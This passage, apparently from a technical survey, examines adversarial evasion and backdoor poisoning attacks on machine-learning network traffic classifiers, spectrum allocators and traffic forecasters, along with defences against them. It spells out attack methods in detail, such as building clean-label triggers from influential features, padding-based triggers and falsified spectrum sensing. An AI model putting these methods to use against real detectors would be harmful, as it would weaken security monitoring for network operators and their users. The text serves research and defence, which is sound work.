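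After retraining, their figure of 24% is still lower than Mockingbird's. But their threat model gives the evader the weights of the classifier it wants to mislead. If this includes the retrained classifier, the evader could compute new perturbations after the retraining. A Tor user couldn't, because an observer has no reason to publish a retrained model. The user would have to rely on perturbations computed for one classifier also misleading another. With 500 dummies, a differently built convolutional network made 86% as many errors as the one used to compute the perturbation, but with 100 dummies it made only 31% as many.

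Nasr and colleagues also perturbed timing alone. Changing the gaps between packets by amounts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds caused Var-CNN to mislabel 97% of page loads, or 92% when the changes had to resemble natural network jitter. The method still adds delay, because a relay can shorten the gap between two packets only by delaying the first.

An observer can defeat timing perturbations by ignoring timing. When Shadbeh and colleagues added a random delay of up to 20 milliseconds to each gap, Robust Fingerprinting's recall fell from 98% to 31%, while Deep Fingerprinting, which ignores timing, lost about three percentage points. Such delays also slow the user's traffic, and total about 50 seconds over 5,000 cells.

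Flow correlation is harder to protect in this way, because the observer needs the timing to match the two ends of a connection. DeepCorr, a neural network for flow correlation, could find 79% of matches at a false positive rate of 0.01%, but timing changes with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds cut this to 21%. Training on the perturbations raised it only to 32%. Timing perturbations therefore look more useful against flow correlation than against fingerprinting.

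Using the method on Tor would require both the client and the first relay to insert dummies. Nasr and colleagues propose doing this with a pluggable transport, an add-on that changes how traffic between them looks.

### Padding and dummy bursts against application classifiers

*Adversarial Network Traffic* uses perturbations prepared in advance against application classification. The test data, a public collection called ISCXVPN2016, include calls, chats, email and streaming. The paper presents one attack for each kind of input that a convolutional classifier may use:

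| Attack | What the classifier reads | What the evader adds |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPad | The bytes of a single packet | Crafted bytes at the start or end of the payload |
| AdvPay | The bytes of a flow's first packets | One dummy packet with crafted contents |
| AdvBurst | The sizes or timing of a flow's first packets | Dummy packets with crafted sizes or gaps at the end of one burst |

For AdvPad, the evader starts with a string of random bytes and recorded packets from one class, such as calls. The evader adds the beginning of the string to each packet, up to a chosen overhead. At 10% overhead, a 600-byte packet gets the first 60 bytes. The evader then computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the string, changes the bytes slightly to raise the loss, and repeats the process with other packets. During the attack, the evader adds the finished string to every new packet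 without further calculation, so no packet has to wait for later ones.

AdvBurst trains a short list of packet sizes or gaps in the same way. If a reply has packets of 1,400, 1,400 and 900 bytes, the evader might append dummy packets of 200 and 1,100 bytes in the same direction. When the evader had full knowledge of the classifiers, every classifier recognised a much smaller share of each class after small additions like these.

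AdvPad works only if its crafted bytes reach the classifier unchanged. Encryption would make them look random, so they have to go in a layer outside the encryption. The same string also appears in every packet, so an observer who has identified it can strip it out before classification. AdvBurst avoids both problems, because encryption doesn't hide sizes and timing, and ordinary packets may have the same sizes as the dummies. The observer would have to retrain the classifier to counter AdvBurst.

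### Learning from a censor's decisions

A person behind a censor's firewall doesn't know which features the classifier uses and can't compute its gradient. Their only feedback is whether a connection gets through. *Amoeba* uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards.

The program handles one packet at a time. Its state is the record of all original packets so far and what it did with each one. A neural network compresses this record to a fixed length. The action is the size and timing of the next packet to send. The program may pad a packet or divide it, but the parts must add up to at least the original size. For example, it could send a 1,500-byte packet as two packets of 700 and 850 bytes, which include 50 bytes of padding. It may delay packets but never send them early.

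The reward comes from the censor's decision. If π(a|s) is the probability that the program chooses action a in state s, training adjusts the network's weights θ by

θ ← θ + α · average of [ ∇ log π(a|s) · Q(s, a) ],

where α is a small step size, the gradient is with respect to the weights, and Q is the total reward that the program can expect after taking that action. Actions that lead to more reward become more likely. A packet size may bring no immediate benefit and still get a high Q because it makes the whole connection look harmless later. This lets the program plan for a flow whose remaining packets it hasn't received.

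In tests with Tor and TLS tunnels, an average of about 94% of the disguised flows passed as ordinary traffic across several types of classifier. Some of these, including decision trees, have no gradient, so gradient-based methods cannot be used against them. Disguises learned against one classifier also worked on others, mainly those of a similar design.

The method needs many trial connections, and a real censor may block the ports or addresses used in failed ones. The threat model assumes that the evader has many machines on both sides of the firewall, which suits an organisation that distributes anti-censorship software better than a single user. It also limits the censor to passive observation. A real censor could connect to a suspected server and test how it responds, and changing packet sizes does not protect against that.

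Once a censor has examples of disguised flows, it can retrain its classifier on them, and the program would then have to learn again. The low base rate of tunnels limits how strict the new classifier can be. Suppose one connection in 1,000 is a tunnel, and a classifier catches 95% of tunnels with a false positive rate of 1%. It would block about ten ordinary connections for each tunnel. A censor that wants to avoid this has to let more uncertain connections through, which makes evasion easier.

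### Certified traffic classifiers

Retraining protects a classifier against known perturbations, while certification covers every perturbation up to a given size. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to a detector built on a large language model. Here the evader is a network attacker, and the defender operates the classifier. The certificate covers only changes to features that the assumed attacker can control, because covering other features would weaken it.

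The paper measures success by certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test flows that get the correct label and have a certified radius of at least r. If a detector labels 90 of 100 flows correctly but only 60 of those have a large enough radius, its certified accuracy is 60%. An abstention counts as a failure. Requiring the correct label prevents a detector from scoring well by giving every flow the same stable but wrong label.

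The certified radii are 0.05 and 0.15, measured as straight-line distance over all the controllable features. The paper's benchmark attack can change each of these features by 0.05, for a total distance of 0.19 to 0.26, so even the larger radius doesn't cover it. A distance of 0.15 allows changes of 0.05 to nine features (0.05 · √9 = 0.15), whereas the attack can change roughly 14 to 27.

Straight-line distance is also a poor measure of the effect of dummy packets on a classifier that reads the sequence of directions. If a flow alternates between out (+1) and in (−1), one dummy at the start shifts every later packet by one place. In a window of six packets, five entries then change by 2 each, which gives a distance of about 4.5. A certificate that covers only small distances gives no protection against this one packet. To certify a fingerprinting classifier against padding, an observer would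 need a guarantee based on the number of inserted packets.

### What Tor has deployed

Tor's circuit padding doesn't disguise ordinary page loads. Conflux, a newer feature designed to reduce congestion, has a larger effect on fingerprinting. It splits a connection between two circuits, which usually have different guards and always share an exit. By default, each end prioritizes the circuit with the shorter round-trip time and may switch repeatedly during a page load.

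A guard on one of the two circuits receives only part of the page. Shadbeh and colleagues found that their guard received less than half of the cells in about 65% of monitored visits. Deep Fingerprinting's F1 score fell from 0.939 to 0.379 in the test from Australia to Canada. Robust Fingerprinting scored higher when the networks were similar, reaching 0.547 after training on visits from the United Kingdom.

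A fast guard can recover much of this loss, because Conflux sends it more of the traffic. Shadbeh and colleagues simulated one by adding 128 milliseconds of delay to the connections with all other guards. Their guard then typically received 76% of a page load, up from 42%, and was much more likely to get the beginning, which is the most informative part. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, Robust Fingerprinting's recall rose from 52% to 88%. They suggest that Tor could make the scheduling depend less on delay.

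Conflux doesn't cover all Tor traffic either. After removing abusive connections, researchers classed about 74% of the remaining circuits at their guard as non-Conflux. Older clients and connections to onion services don't support it. The user's internet provider can observe both circuits, so Conflux gives no protection against it.

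## Backdoors in traffic classifiers

An attacker planting a backdoor in a traffic classifier needs a trigger that real traffic can carry and that is still present after software converts the traffic into features. Severi and colleagues designed such an attack for someone who can add connections to the training traffic but can't alter other people's connections or choose any labels. Severi's doctoral thesis, *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments* (2024), describes the same study in detail.

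The main target is a detector of botnet traffic, the communication of computers that criminals control remotely through malware. The attacker wants the detector to label botnet traffic as benign. The attacker contributes only harmless connections to the training data, and the defender correctly labels them as benign, so this is a clean-label attack.

The detector uses logs from Zeek, a monitoring tool that writes one entry per connection. Each entry includes the connection's addresses, port, protocol, duration and final state, and the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction. Software computes the 30-second statistics described earlier separately for each internal computer and destination port. Each set of statistics, called a window below, is one example for the model.

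### From influential features to a trigger

The attacker builds the trigger in five phases. The toy numbers here use only two features.

1. **Pick influential features.** The attacker estimates which features most affect the detector's decision. Suppose they are the number of completed connections and the largest number of packets in any one connection.
2. **Set target values.** Added connections can raise counts and maxima but not lower them, so the targets should be high, for example 40 connections and 200 packets.
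3. **Find a real window near the targets.** The attacker searches its own recordings. Windows with the values (38, 190), (60, 210) and (12, 205) lie at distances of about 10, 22 and 28 from (40, 200), so it chooses the first.
4. **Extract the connections.** The attacker takes the consecutive log entries that produced those values. They come from real traffic, so their fields are consistent with each other.
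5. **Inject them.** The attacker makes the same connections on the monitored network, as part of traffic that the defender will label benign.

To use the backdoor, the attacker makes an infected computer open these connections during its botnet activity. If the computer has completed five other connections in that window, the count becomes 43 instead of 38. The largest number of packets stays at 190 unless one of the computer's other connections has more. The trigger's values therefore vary with the surrounding traffic, so the backdoor works only if the model learns a range of values.

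The botnet's own connections stay as they were, so this design avoids most of the limits on altering packets.

### Three ways to rank features

SHAP, the explanation method that Salmi and Bogucka used to place a trigger in a radio signal, calculates how much each feature contributes to a single prediction. That contribution depends on which other features are already included, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the features could be added. For example, the detector's score for "botnet" might be 0.3 with neither of two features, 0.5 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 0.9 with both. Adding A raises the score by 0.2 if A comes first and by 0.5 if it comes after B, so A's contribution is the average, 0.35. B's contribution, calculated the same way, is 0.25. Together they account for the full rise of 0.6. The attacker then combines the contributions from many predictions into one ranking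 of the features.

With hundreds of features, there are too many possible orders of the features to try them all, so software samples them. Even with sampling, SHAP requires many queries to the detector, which is unlikely to answer them if it is inside a company's network.

The other two methods need only the attacker's own recordings. The attacker trains a decision tree on them, which sorts windows by a series of yes-or-no questions about single features, and ranks the features by how well their questions separate the classes. Take 100 windows, half of them botnet traffic. A question about the number of connections divides them into a group with 40 botnet and 10 benign windows and a group with 10 and 40. One measure is the Gini impurity,

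1 − Σ p_i²,

where p_i is the share of class i. It is 0.5 before the split and 0.32 in each group afterwards, a reduction of 0.18. The entropy, calculated with base-2 logarithms, falls from 1 bit to 0.72, a reduction of 0.28. A feature's importance is the total reduction from all the questions about it.

The attack uses the eight highest-ranked features. On the botnet data, entropy worked best on average, and SHAP was no better than the two methods that require no queries. Choosing eight features at random worked only sometimes. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the detector, but does need to know which features it uses and to have labelled traffic similar to the defender's.

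### Generating connections that look ordinary

The connections from phase 4 form the full trigger. Severi and colleagues also tried a reduced trigger, which uses fewer connections, and a generated trigger, whose connections come from a statistical model of normal traffic.

That model is a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each log field to the fields that depend on it. It breaks the probability of a whole log entry into smaller pieces:

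P(entry) = product over all fields of P(field | the fields it depends on).

The attacker first fixes the fields that matter for the trigger, such as TCP on port 80, then draws the remaining fields one at a time, each from the values that usually accompany those already drawn. Drawing every field independently could produce an entry with two packets and 50,000 bytes, which the limit on packet size rules out. To avoid this, the attacker draws the number of packets, then draws a size for each packet from a smooth curve fitted to real traffic and adds up the sizes. For example, four packets of 60, 1,400, 1,400 and 300 bytes give an entry with 3,160 bytes.

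The generated triggers contained fewer connections than the other two kinds, but Severi acknowledges that the method can produce connections that TCP does not allow. He suggests checking each connection against a formal model of the protocol and discarding those that fail. The full trigger avoids this problem except in a few protocols such as FTP, where one connection depends on another that may fall outside the extracted stretch.

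### Results on botnet traffic

The main tests use CTU-13, a dataset recorded on a university network. Its Neris botnet scenario has about nine million connections from three recording periods. Two periods served as training data. The attacker received 15% of the connections from the third, and the rest served as test data. The attacker therefore had recordings from the defender's own network, which an outsider would first have to obtain.

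The two kinds of detector were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, and a fully connected neural network. Without poisoning, the boosted trees had an F1 score of 0.959 and the neural network had one of 0.927.

With the entropy ranking, the attack on the trees succeeded up to 70% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and 95% of the time at 1%. On average, F1 on clean data fell by less than 0.037. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, a later paper by the same group (Severi, Boboila and colleagues), reports averages over the entropy and SHAP rankings. By that measure, the attack on the trees succeeded 51% of the time at 0.1%, 88% at 1% and 80% at 5%. These averages are probably better estimates of what an attacker could expect, because an attacker can't know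 beforehand which ranking will work best.

The neural network was generally more resistant:

| Trigger | Trees, at least 0.5% poisoned | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Above 80% | About 70% |
| Reduced | Above 80% | About 40% |
| Generated | Above 80% | Above 70% |

The generated trigger's result on the neural network may not come from a backdoor. In a longer version of the later paper, with the same title, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) state that this trigger makes the neural network err even when nobody has poisoned the training data. The added connections then work as an evasion attack. The success rate in these experiments counts only windows that a clean model labels correctly without the trigger. This excludes errors the model would have made anyway, but not errors that the trigger causes by itself. To isolate the backdoor's effect, one would have to add the trigger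 to the same windows and run them through a clean model.

Success also varied widely between runs, so an attacker who needs the backdoor to work at a particular time can't rely on the average success rate. Larger triggers tended to work better.

### Can a defender see the poison?

Severi tested the triggers' stealth with an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data. It repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats a point as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. He trained it on clean data equal in size to 10% of the training set. At a poisoning rate of 1%, its F1 score for finding poisoned windows was between 0.012 and 0.019, and the area under its precision-recall curve was between 0.045 and 0.099. A perfect detector would have an area of 1, and random guessing would have an area of about 0.01 if 1% of the tested windows were poisoned.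 The isolation forest therefore did better than random guessing, but not nearly well enough to be useful.

In this test, the generated trigger was slightly easier to find than the others with the entropy ranking. Its area was 0.078, compared with 0.056 for the full trigger and 0.045 for the reduced one.

The evidence that generated triggers are stealthier comes from another test, which compares the values of each log field in the poisoned and clean training data. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no values in common. The benign connections in the clean training and test data have an average distance of 0.24, and all three triggers gave smaller distances than this. The generated trigger gave the smallest.

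This test is too easy for the attacker to pass because it compares whole training sets, in which most of the connections are the same. If the attacker supplied 1% of the connections and none of their values occurred anywhere else, the distance would still be only about 0.07. Such connections would have to make up about 11% of the training set for the distance to reach 0.24. The ranking of the three triggers may still be informative, but a distance below 0.24 doesn't show that an inspector would mistake the added connections for normal ones.

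### Other features and other tasks

The attack was much weaker against a detector with learned features. This detector uses an autoencoder to compress blocks of 100 connections into a few numbers, which a neural network then classifies. The attacker inserted triggers of 50 connections, because smaller ones didn't work well enough:

| Poisoning rate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
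| Success rate | 1.3% | 6.6% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 40.6% | 63.4% |

The trigger fills half of every poisoned block, but it almost never works at a 1% poisoning rate. The autoencoder learns to reproduce its input without labels, so training does not reward it for preserving a rare pattern just because it would help predict "benign". Much of the attack's strength at low poisoning rates therefore depends on features that directly give a count or a maximum.

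Severi and colleagues also attacked a botnet detector trained on CIC-IDS 2018, a newer dataset with the Zeus and Ares malware, and two application classifiers trained on ISCX 2016. In the application tasks, an employee wants to disguise forbidden video streaming as a file transfer or a chat. The trends were similar, and F1 on clean data fell by 0.002 to 0.046. SHAP worked better on the application tasks than on the botnet data.

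The application datasets are so small that 0.1% of the chat-and-video training data is a single window, and only 80 test windows carried the trigger. The unpoisoned classifiers were also less reliable, with F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.80 for files and video. These tests show that the method isn't limited to botnets, but their exact success rates are less informative.

### Defences designed for other models

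Severi and colleagues tested several existing defences on the neural network. Activation clustering, which looks for two groups in the network's internal outputs, never found the poisoned windows. The groups it flagged had 20 to 100 members, far fewer than the number of poisoned windows in most tests.

Spectral signatures, another defence, finds the direction along which the network's internal outputs vary most and removes the points farthest out along it. It did no better than chance. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the training data had 7,152 poisoned windows, but only 54 of the 1,000 windows that the method removed were poisoned. Removing 1,000 at random would catch about 50. At 0.5%, the method caught 4.8 on average, and random removal would catch about five. Severi and colleagues suggest that these small networks form different internal representations from the image classifiers the method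 was designed for.

Selective amnesia is a defense that trains the finished network on random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with clean data. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% did not remove the backdoor completely. Clean data is expensive in network security because experts have to check it.

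### Removing suspicious clusters before training

Their own defence works on the training data, so it can protect any kind of model. It exploits the fact that the attacker chooses influential features:

1. Rank the features with a decision tree and keep the top four of about 1,100.
2. Group the benign windows into clusters with similar values of these four.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with the malicious windows.
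4. Calculate this model's loss on every other cluster, add the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the training data, and train again.
5. Repeat until the training data includes 80% of the clusters. Discard the rest, or keep them but overwrite their most important features with values from clean windows.

The poisoned windows share the trigger's values, so they tend to form small clusters of their own. A model that hasn't learned the trigger has a high loss on them, because they are labeled "benign" but have values it doesn't associate with benign traffic. In one experiment with about 700 clusters, adding any one of the other suspicious clusters to the training data hardly reduced the loss on the poisoned cluster.

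The results for the full trigger on the trees were good:

| Poisoning rate | Success, no defence | Success after discarding | F1 after discarding | Success after overwriting | F1 after overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0% | 85.9% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 94.8% | 11.0% | 93.2% |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 95.4% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0% | 87.1% | 9.3% | 92.6% |
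| 5% | 79.9% | 0% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 95.3% |

Discarding clusters sometimes reduces F1 by about ten percentage points, because it also removes rare but legitimate traffic. Overwriting keeps more of this traffic but lets more attacks through.

The defence reduced the neural network's performance too much to be usable. After it discarded training windows, the network's F1 score was 46% to 65%, compared with about 93% for an undefended network on clean data. The network's false positive rate was 0.8% to 1.6%, or 800 to 1,600 false alarms per 100,000 benign windows, compared with 0.02% to 0.21% for the trees. The defence also left 11% to 32% of the poisoned windows in the network's training data.

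The generated trigger was harder to filter out, and between 31% and 65% of its windows remained in the training data for the trees. Severi and colleagues consider this acceptable because the generated trigger has limited success. That is difficult to reconcile with their 2023 result, where the trigger succeeded more than 80% of the time on the trees at poisoning rates of 0.5% and above. At a poisoning rate of 5%, if 65% of the poisoned windows remained, they would make up more than 3% of the original training set.

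An attacker who knows about this defence could adapt to it by choosing less influential features that the clustering ignores, though Severi and colleagues expect such a trigger to work less well. The attacker could instead try to place the poisoned windows inside the largest cluster, use several triggers that end up in different clusters, or add noisy traffic elsewhere to make other clusters look more suspicious. The paper discusses these possibilities but doesn't test them, so its results apply only to attackers who don't know about the defence.

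### Padding as a trigger

Other attacks change packets rather than adding whole connections. In *Backdoor Poisoning of Encrypted Traffic Classifiers*, Holodnak, Brown and colleagues (2022) use padding as the trigger, which leaves the encrypted content intact. They found the attack highly successful when the attacker could also change labels. It was less successful when the attacker could change only the traffic, and the results then depended on the amount of padding and the target class.

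The 2022 paper *TrojanFlow* assumes a much more powerful attacker, who trains the classifier and delivers it to the victim, as in outsourced training for radio classifiers. The victim checks only the classifier's accuracy.

The classifier takes the sizes of 256 packets. A second neural network, the generator, takes the sizes x of the current packets and those of the preceding flow, and outputs a number m of padding bytes for each packet. The altered sizes are

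x′ = min(x + max(round(m), 0), 1,514),

where 1,514 bytes is the largest permitted size, including headers. If the generator outputs 23.4 for a 600-byte packet, the packet grows to 623 bytes. An output of −12 leaves a packet unchanged.

The attacker trains the classifier and the generator in turn. The classifier learns correct labels for clean flows and the target label for altered ones. The generator learns to get the target label with as little padding as possible. The attacker poisons 20% of the flows in the other classes. The attacker also cuts random stretches out of each flow, because there is no way to know where the victim's recording will start.

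Each flow gets its own padding pattern, so a defender can't search for one fixed trigger. *TrojanFlow* reports that the backdoor withstood five existing defences. But the generator needs the sizes of all 256 packets before it pads the first one. Those sizes can be known in advance for a file transfer but not for a live conversation, and the paper says the attack must not disturb internet calls.

The test data may also make both the classifier and the attack look more reliable than they are. The experiment uses about 20,000 packets from each of ten applications and cuts 1,000 random samples of 256 packets from each application's traffic, so the average packet appears in about 13 samples. If the samples were drawn before the data was divided into training and test sets, as the description implies, many test samples share packets with training samples.

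### Extra packets from the attacker's own devices

The attacker in *PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) is closer to that of Severi and colleagues. It owns some devices, records their ordinary traffic and supplies the recordings to someone training an intrusion detector for networks of sensors and industrial equipment. It contributes only benign traffic and can't choose labels or influence the training. The defender gets malicious examples from trusted sources.

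The trigger is a burst of extra packets. A program goes through the recording and selects a certain share of packets at random. If no reply follows a selected packet within a set time, the program inserts

min(B, ⌊gap / D⌋)

trigger packets after it. B is the maximum burst length, D the delay between trigger packets, and the gap is the time until the next packet in the recording. With B = 5, D = 2 milliseconds and a gap of 7 milliseconds, it inserts three. This keeps the burst from running past the next real packet.

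If there is a reply, the program inserts packets in both directions. For TCP, these are a request to open a connection and a reply that resets it, which together resemble a refused connection. Copying old packets into the recording would cause the analysis program Wireshark to issue warnings, for instance about an acknowledgement of data that nobody sent. The crafted pairs are meant to avoid this. However, an analyst might still notice them, because many refused connections in quick succession can be a sign that someone is scanning the network.

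Chathoth and Lee report that poisoning 1% or less of the training data is enough to plant a backdoor, that controlling a single device can be enough to do this, and that activation clustering has difficulty finding the poisoned data. They call the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the model's design. The attacker still has to know which features the detector uses, as in the attack by Severi and colleagues.

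### A backdoor in an observer's fingerprinting classifier

TrapFlow, a method from 2024, uses a backdoor to protect Tor users from website fingerprinting. The defender adds a pattern of dummy packets to the traffic of visits to one page. If an observer trains a classifier on this traffic, it learns to associate the pattern with that page. When users visit other pages, the defender can add the same pattern, and the classifier labels these visits as the first page.

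The observer visits the pages and labels the recordings itself, so the poisoned visits get the correct label without any effort by the defender. The method also requires that the observer's training data lack the pattern on all the other pages, which is much less certain. If Tor added the pattern automatically, the observer's own visits to those pages would contain it too, with correct labels, and the classifier would learn to ignore it.

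The defender would therefore have to distinguish the observer's visits from those of real users, which Tor is designed to prevent. The defender could instead wait until the observer has finished training before adding the pattern to other pages. This would work only until the observer retrained, which it has to do regularly because pages change.

An optional defence might have a better chance if many users turned it on. Suppose the observer used real page loads as examples of unmonitored traffic, as Shadbeh and colleagues did, but left the defence off for its own visits. The classifier would then learn to associate the pattern with unmonitored pages, and might not recognise users who visited a monitored page with the defence on. The observer could try to prevent this by turning the defence on for half of its own visits.

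### Getting the traffic into the training set

All of these attacks depend on a particular path into the training:

| Attack | Labels | Training | What the attacker adds | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues | No control | No control | Connections | Knows the features and has similar traffic |
| Holodnak and colleagues | Control in the more successful version | No control | Padding in packets | The far end must tolerate or remove the padding |
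| *TrojanFlow* | Full control | Full control | Padding in packets | Victim accepts a finished model, and the receiver removes the padding |
| Chathoth and Lee | No control | No control | Packets | Knows the features and supplies recordings |
| TrapFlow | Observer labels correctly | No control | Dummy packets | Observer trains on poisoned visits to one page only |

In attacks like *TrojanFlow*, the attacker supplies the whole model and so doesn't need to add traffic to a company's training data, which would be difficult for an outsider. A buyer would therefore have to ask who trained the model.

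Whether an attack that only adds traffic is practical depends on where the defender gets its data. Severi and colleagues name network monitoring and crowdsourced feeds as possible ways to insert the traffic. Anyone can contribute to some crowdsourced collections, but the operators may check contributions or group them by source. The published version of their paper cites one real incident, which the research organisation MITRE lists as "VirusTotal Poisoning 2020". It involved malware files rather than network traffic.

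With network monitoring, the attacker needs control of a machine inside the network while the defender is recording traffic. The amount of traffic needed isn't a great obstacle. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the CTU-13 attack requires about 143 windows of 30 seconds each. A single machine using only one port could produce them in 72 minutes. For a training set 100 times as large, it would need about five days.

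It is harder for the attacker to ensure that the poisoned traffic is labeled benign. The defender must believe the infected machine is healthy, because if anyone discovers the infection before training, all the machine's traffic may be labeled malicious or discarded. The attacker has to stay unnoticed from the time the traffic is recorded until the detector is in use, and usually can't check whether the backdoor worked without risking detection. An attacker who can hide in a network for that long without a backdoor may have little need for one there. The attack makes more sense if the defender sells the same detector to many customers, because one poisoned source could then leave all their networks open to the attacker.

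This also suggests that a defender could limit how many training windows come from any one machine or contributor, a simple precaution that doesn't depend on recognising the trigger. An attacker would then have to control many machines or contributors to supply even 0.1% of the windows. None of these studies tested such a limit, and it would do little against an attacker with a large botnet.

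## Attacks on models that allocate spectrum, power and network capacity

An allocation can be wrong in more ways than a classifier's answer. It can waste capacity, favour some users at the expense of others, or require more power than the transmitter has. Several studies nevertheless report only the model's error, not the harm to users.

### A toy allocation

Suppose a base station splits one watt between two users on separate frequencies. The first user's channel delivers all the power sent over it (a gain of 1) and the second user's delivers a quarter (a gain of 0.25). To treat them equally, a model assigns 0.2 watts to the first and 0.8 watts to the second, so each receives 0.2 watts. If an attacker misleads the model into swapping the shares, the first user receives 0.8 watts and the second receives 0.05 watts, a quarter of what it received before (a 6 dB loss).

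An operator that monitors only total speed might not notice the attack, because the total rises by 4% even though the second user loses almost half its speed. The theoretical maximum speed is log₂(1 + SNR) bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. With 0.02 watts of noise at each receiver, this is 3.46 for each user before the attack, or 6.92 in total. Afterwards it is 5.36 for the first user and 1.81 for the second, or 7.17 in total.

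The attacker could also make the model produce a plan that the base station can't carry out, such as 0.4 watts for one user and 0.8 watts for the other.

An allocation affects later allocations, whereas a modulation classifier's mistake about one recording doesn't change the next recording. If a base station gives a block of spectrum to the wrong user for ten time slots, other requests for that block have to wait. If the model keeps learning from the results of its decisions, an attack may also cause it to learn the wrong thing.

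### Falsified spectrum sensing

Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, study an attack on a radio that may use a channel only when a background transmitter is silent. *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning* (2019) presents an earlier version of the attack. The radio measures the power on the channel during a short sensing period at the start of each time slot. A neural network then uses the last ten measurements to classify the channel as busy or idle. If the channel is classified as idle, the radio sends data for the rest of the slot, and its receiver confirms success with a brief acknowledgement.

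The attacker transmits only during the sensing period, so the radio finds the channel busy and stays silent for the whole slot. To save energy, the attacker does this only when it expects that the radio would otherwise transmit successfully. It predicts this with its own neural network, trained on the power it measures at its own location and on whether an acknowledgement followed. It doesn't have to decode the acknowledgements because it can recognize them by their length and position in the slot.

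In a second attack, the attacker transmits in the same way while the radio is collecting data to retrain its network, and then stops. The simulation covers 500 slots. Throughput in the table is the number of successful transmissions divided by the number of idle slots:

| Attack | Throughput | Transmissions that succeed | Slots in which the radio transmits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 96.9% | 19.6% |
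| Jamming the data | 41.7% | 40.8% | 19.6% |
| False sensing | 3.1% | 75.0% | 0.8% |
| Poisoned retraining | 87.3% | 60.8% | 31.6% |
| Poisoned retraining, then jamming | 37.3% | 26.0% | 31.6% |
| Poisoned retraining, then false sensing | 2.7% | 75.0% | 0.8% |

With the same energy budget, jamming the data does less harm than falsifying the sensing, because data takes up 90% of a slot and sensing only 10%. The energy needed to transmit in every sensing period can jam the data in only one slot out of nine. Even this comparison favours jamming, since the false-sensing attacker predicts success in only about a fifth of the slots and leaves most of its budget unused.

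The attack hardly depends on a weakness in the neural network. With the distances and powers in the simulation, the attacker's signal reaches the radio at about five times the noise power, compared with ten times for the background transmitter. An ordinary detector that compares measured power with a threshold would probably also classify the channel as busy, because the attacker is transmitting. The attacker's own neural network matters more, because the attacker uses it to decide when to transmit.

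Poisoned retraining does exploit learning. The training labels record whether the background transmitter was active, so when the attacker transmits while it is silent, the training data gains examples with high power and the label "idle". After retraining, the radio transmitted in 69 of 390 busy slots, compared with 2 of 404 before. Its own throughput fell only moderately. The background transmitter probably suffered much of the harm, because the radio now interfered with its signal.

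As a defence, the radio deliberately makes some wrong decisions in slots where its neural network is most confident. The attacker then learns from misleading acknowledgements and predicts badly. Throughput under the false-sensing attack rose from 3% to 76% when the radio did this in 60% of slots. But only 18% of its transmissions succeeded, and about 330 failed in 500 slots. Most of these must have collided with the background transmitter, so the defence would be unacceptable on a channel where that transmitter has priority. Sagduyu and colleagues suggest that the receiver could send misleading acknowledgements instead, to avoid the extra interference.

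### Poisoned traffic forecasts

Operators can forecast each cell's traffic to prepare capacity in advance. *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (Zheng and Li, 2022) considers an operator that trains one forecasting model on data from many base stations, some of which an attacker controls. The experiments used Telecom Italia's records of text messages, calls and internet use in Milan and Trentino. Of the 100 cells chosen in each area, 20 were malicious. A malicious cell could change each of its values by up to 20% of the difference between its highest and lowest traffic. It had no access to other cells' data and didn't coordinate with the other malicious cells.

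The attacker looks for the changes δ that

maximise the error of f_θ on clean data, where θ = the weights that minimise the training error on the data with δ added.

This is two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The attacker solves them approximately by training substitute models on its own traffic and using gradients to improve the changes. Most of the operator's data will be clean, so the attacker imitates that mixture by applying each change with a probability of only 20% at every step. Otherwise, all of the attacker's data would be poisoned.

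The operator's defence relies on traffic usually changing gradually. It adds up the differences between neighbouring values in each training example and discards the examples with the largest sums. For traffic of 10, 12, 11 and 13 units, the sum is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. If poisoning changes the values to 10, 14, 8 and 15, the sum rises to 17. The table gives the mean squared error of a recurrent network, with and without this filter:

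| Data | Clean | Poisoned | Poisoned, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, texts | 0.317 | 0.580 | 0.339 |
| Milan, calls | 0.065 | 0.162 | 0.090 |
| Milan, internet | 0.108 | 0.368 | 0.137 |
| Trentino, texts | 2.008 | 3.596 | 2.432 |
| Trentino, calls | 0.672 | 1.140 | 1.537 |
| Trentino, internet | 3.845 | 6.402 | 3.107 |

The filter worked well in five cases but made the forecasts of calls in Trentino worse than poisoning alone did. It also requires an estimate of how many cells are malicious, because the estimate determines how many examples to discard. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for smooth changes, but these experiments don't test that.

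In federated learning, each cell trains the model on its own data and sends the operator only the resulting updates to the weights. A malicious cell can send arbitrary updates. Zheng and Li multiplied harmful updates by 1,000 or more, which increased the forecast error by a factor of more than a hundred million. The operator would immediately notice forecasts that bad. When the operator rejected unusually large updates and kept only those similar to their neighbours, the error was 5% to 16% higher than without an attack in five of the six datasets, but 91% higher in the sixth, which covered text messages in Trentino.

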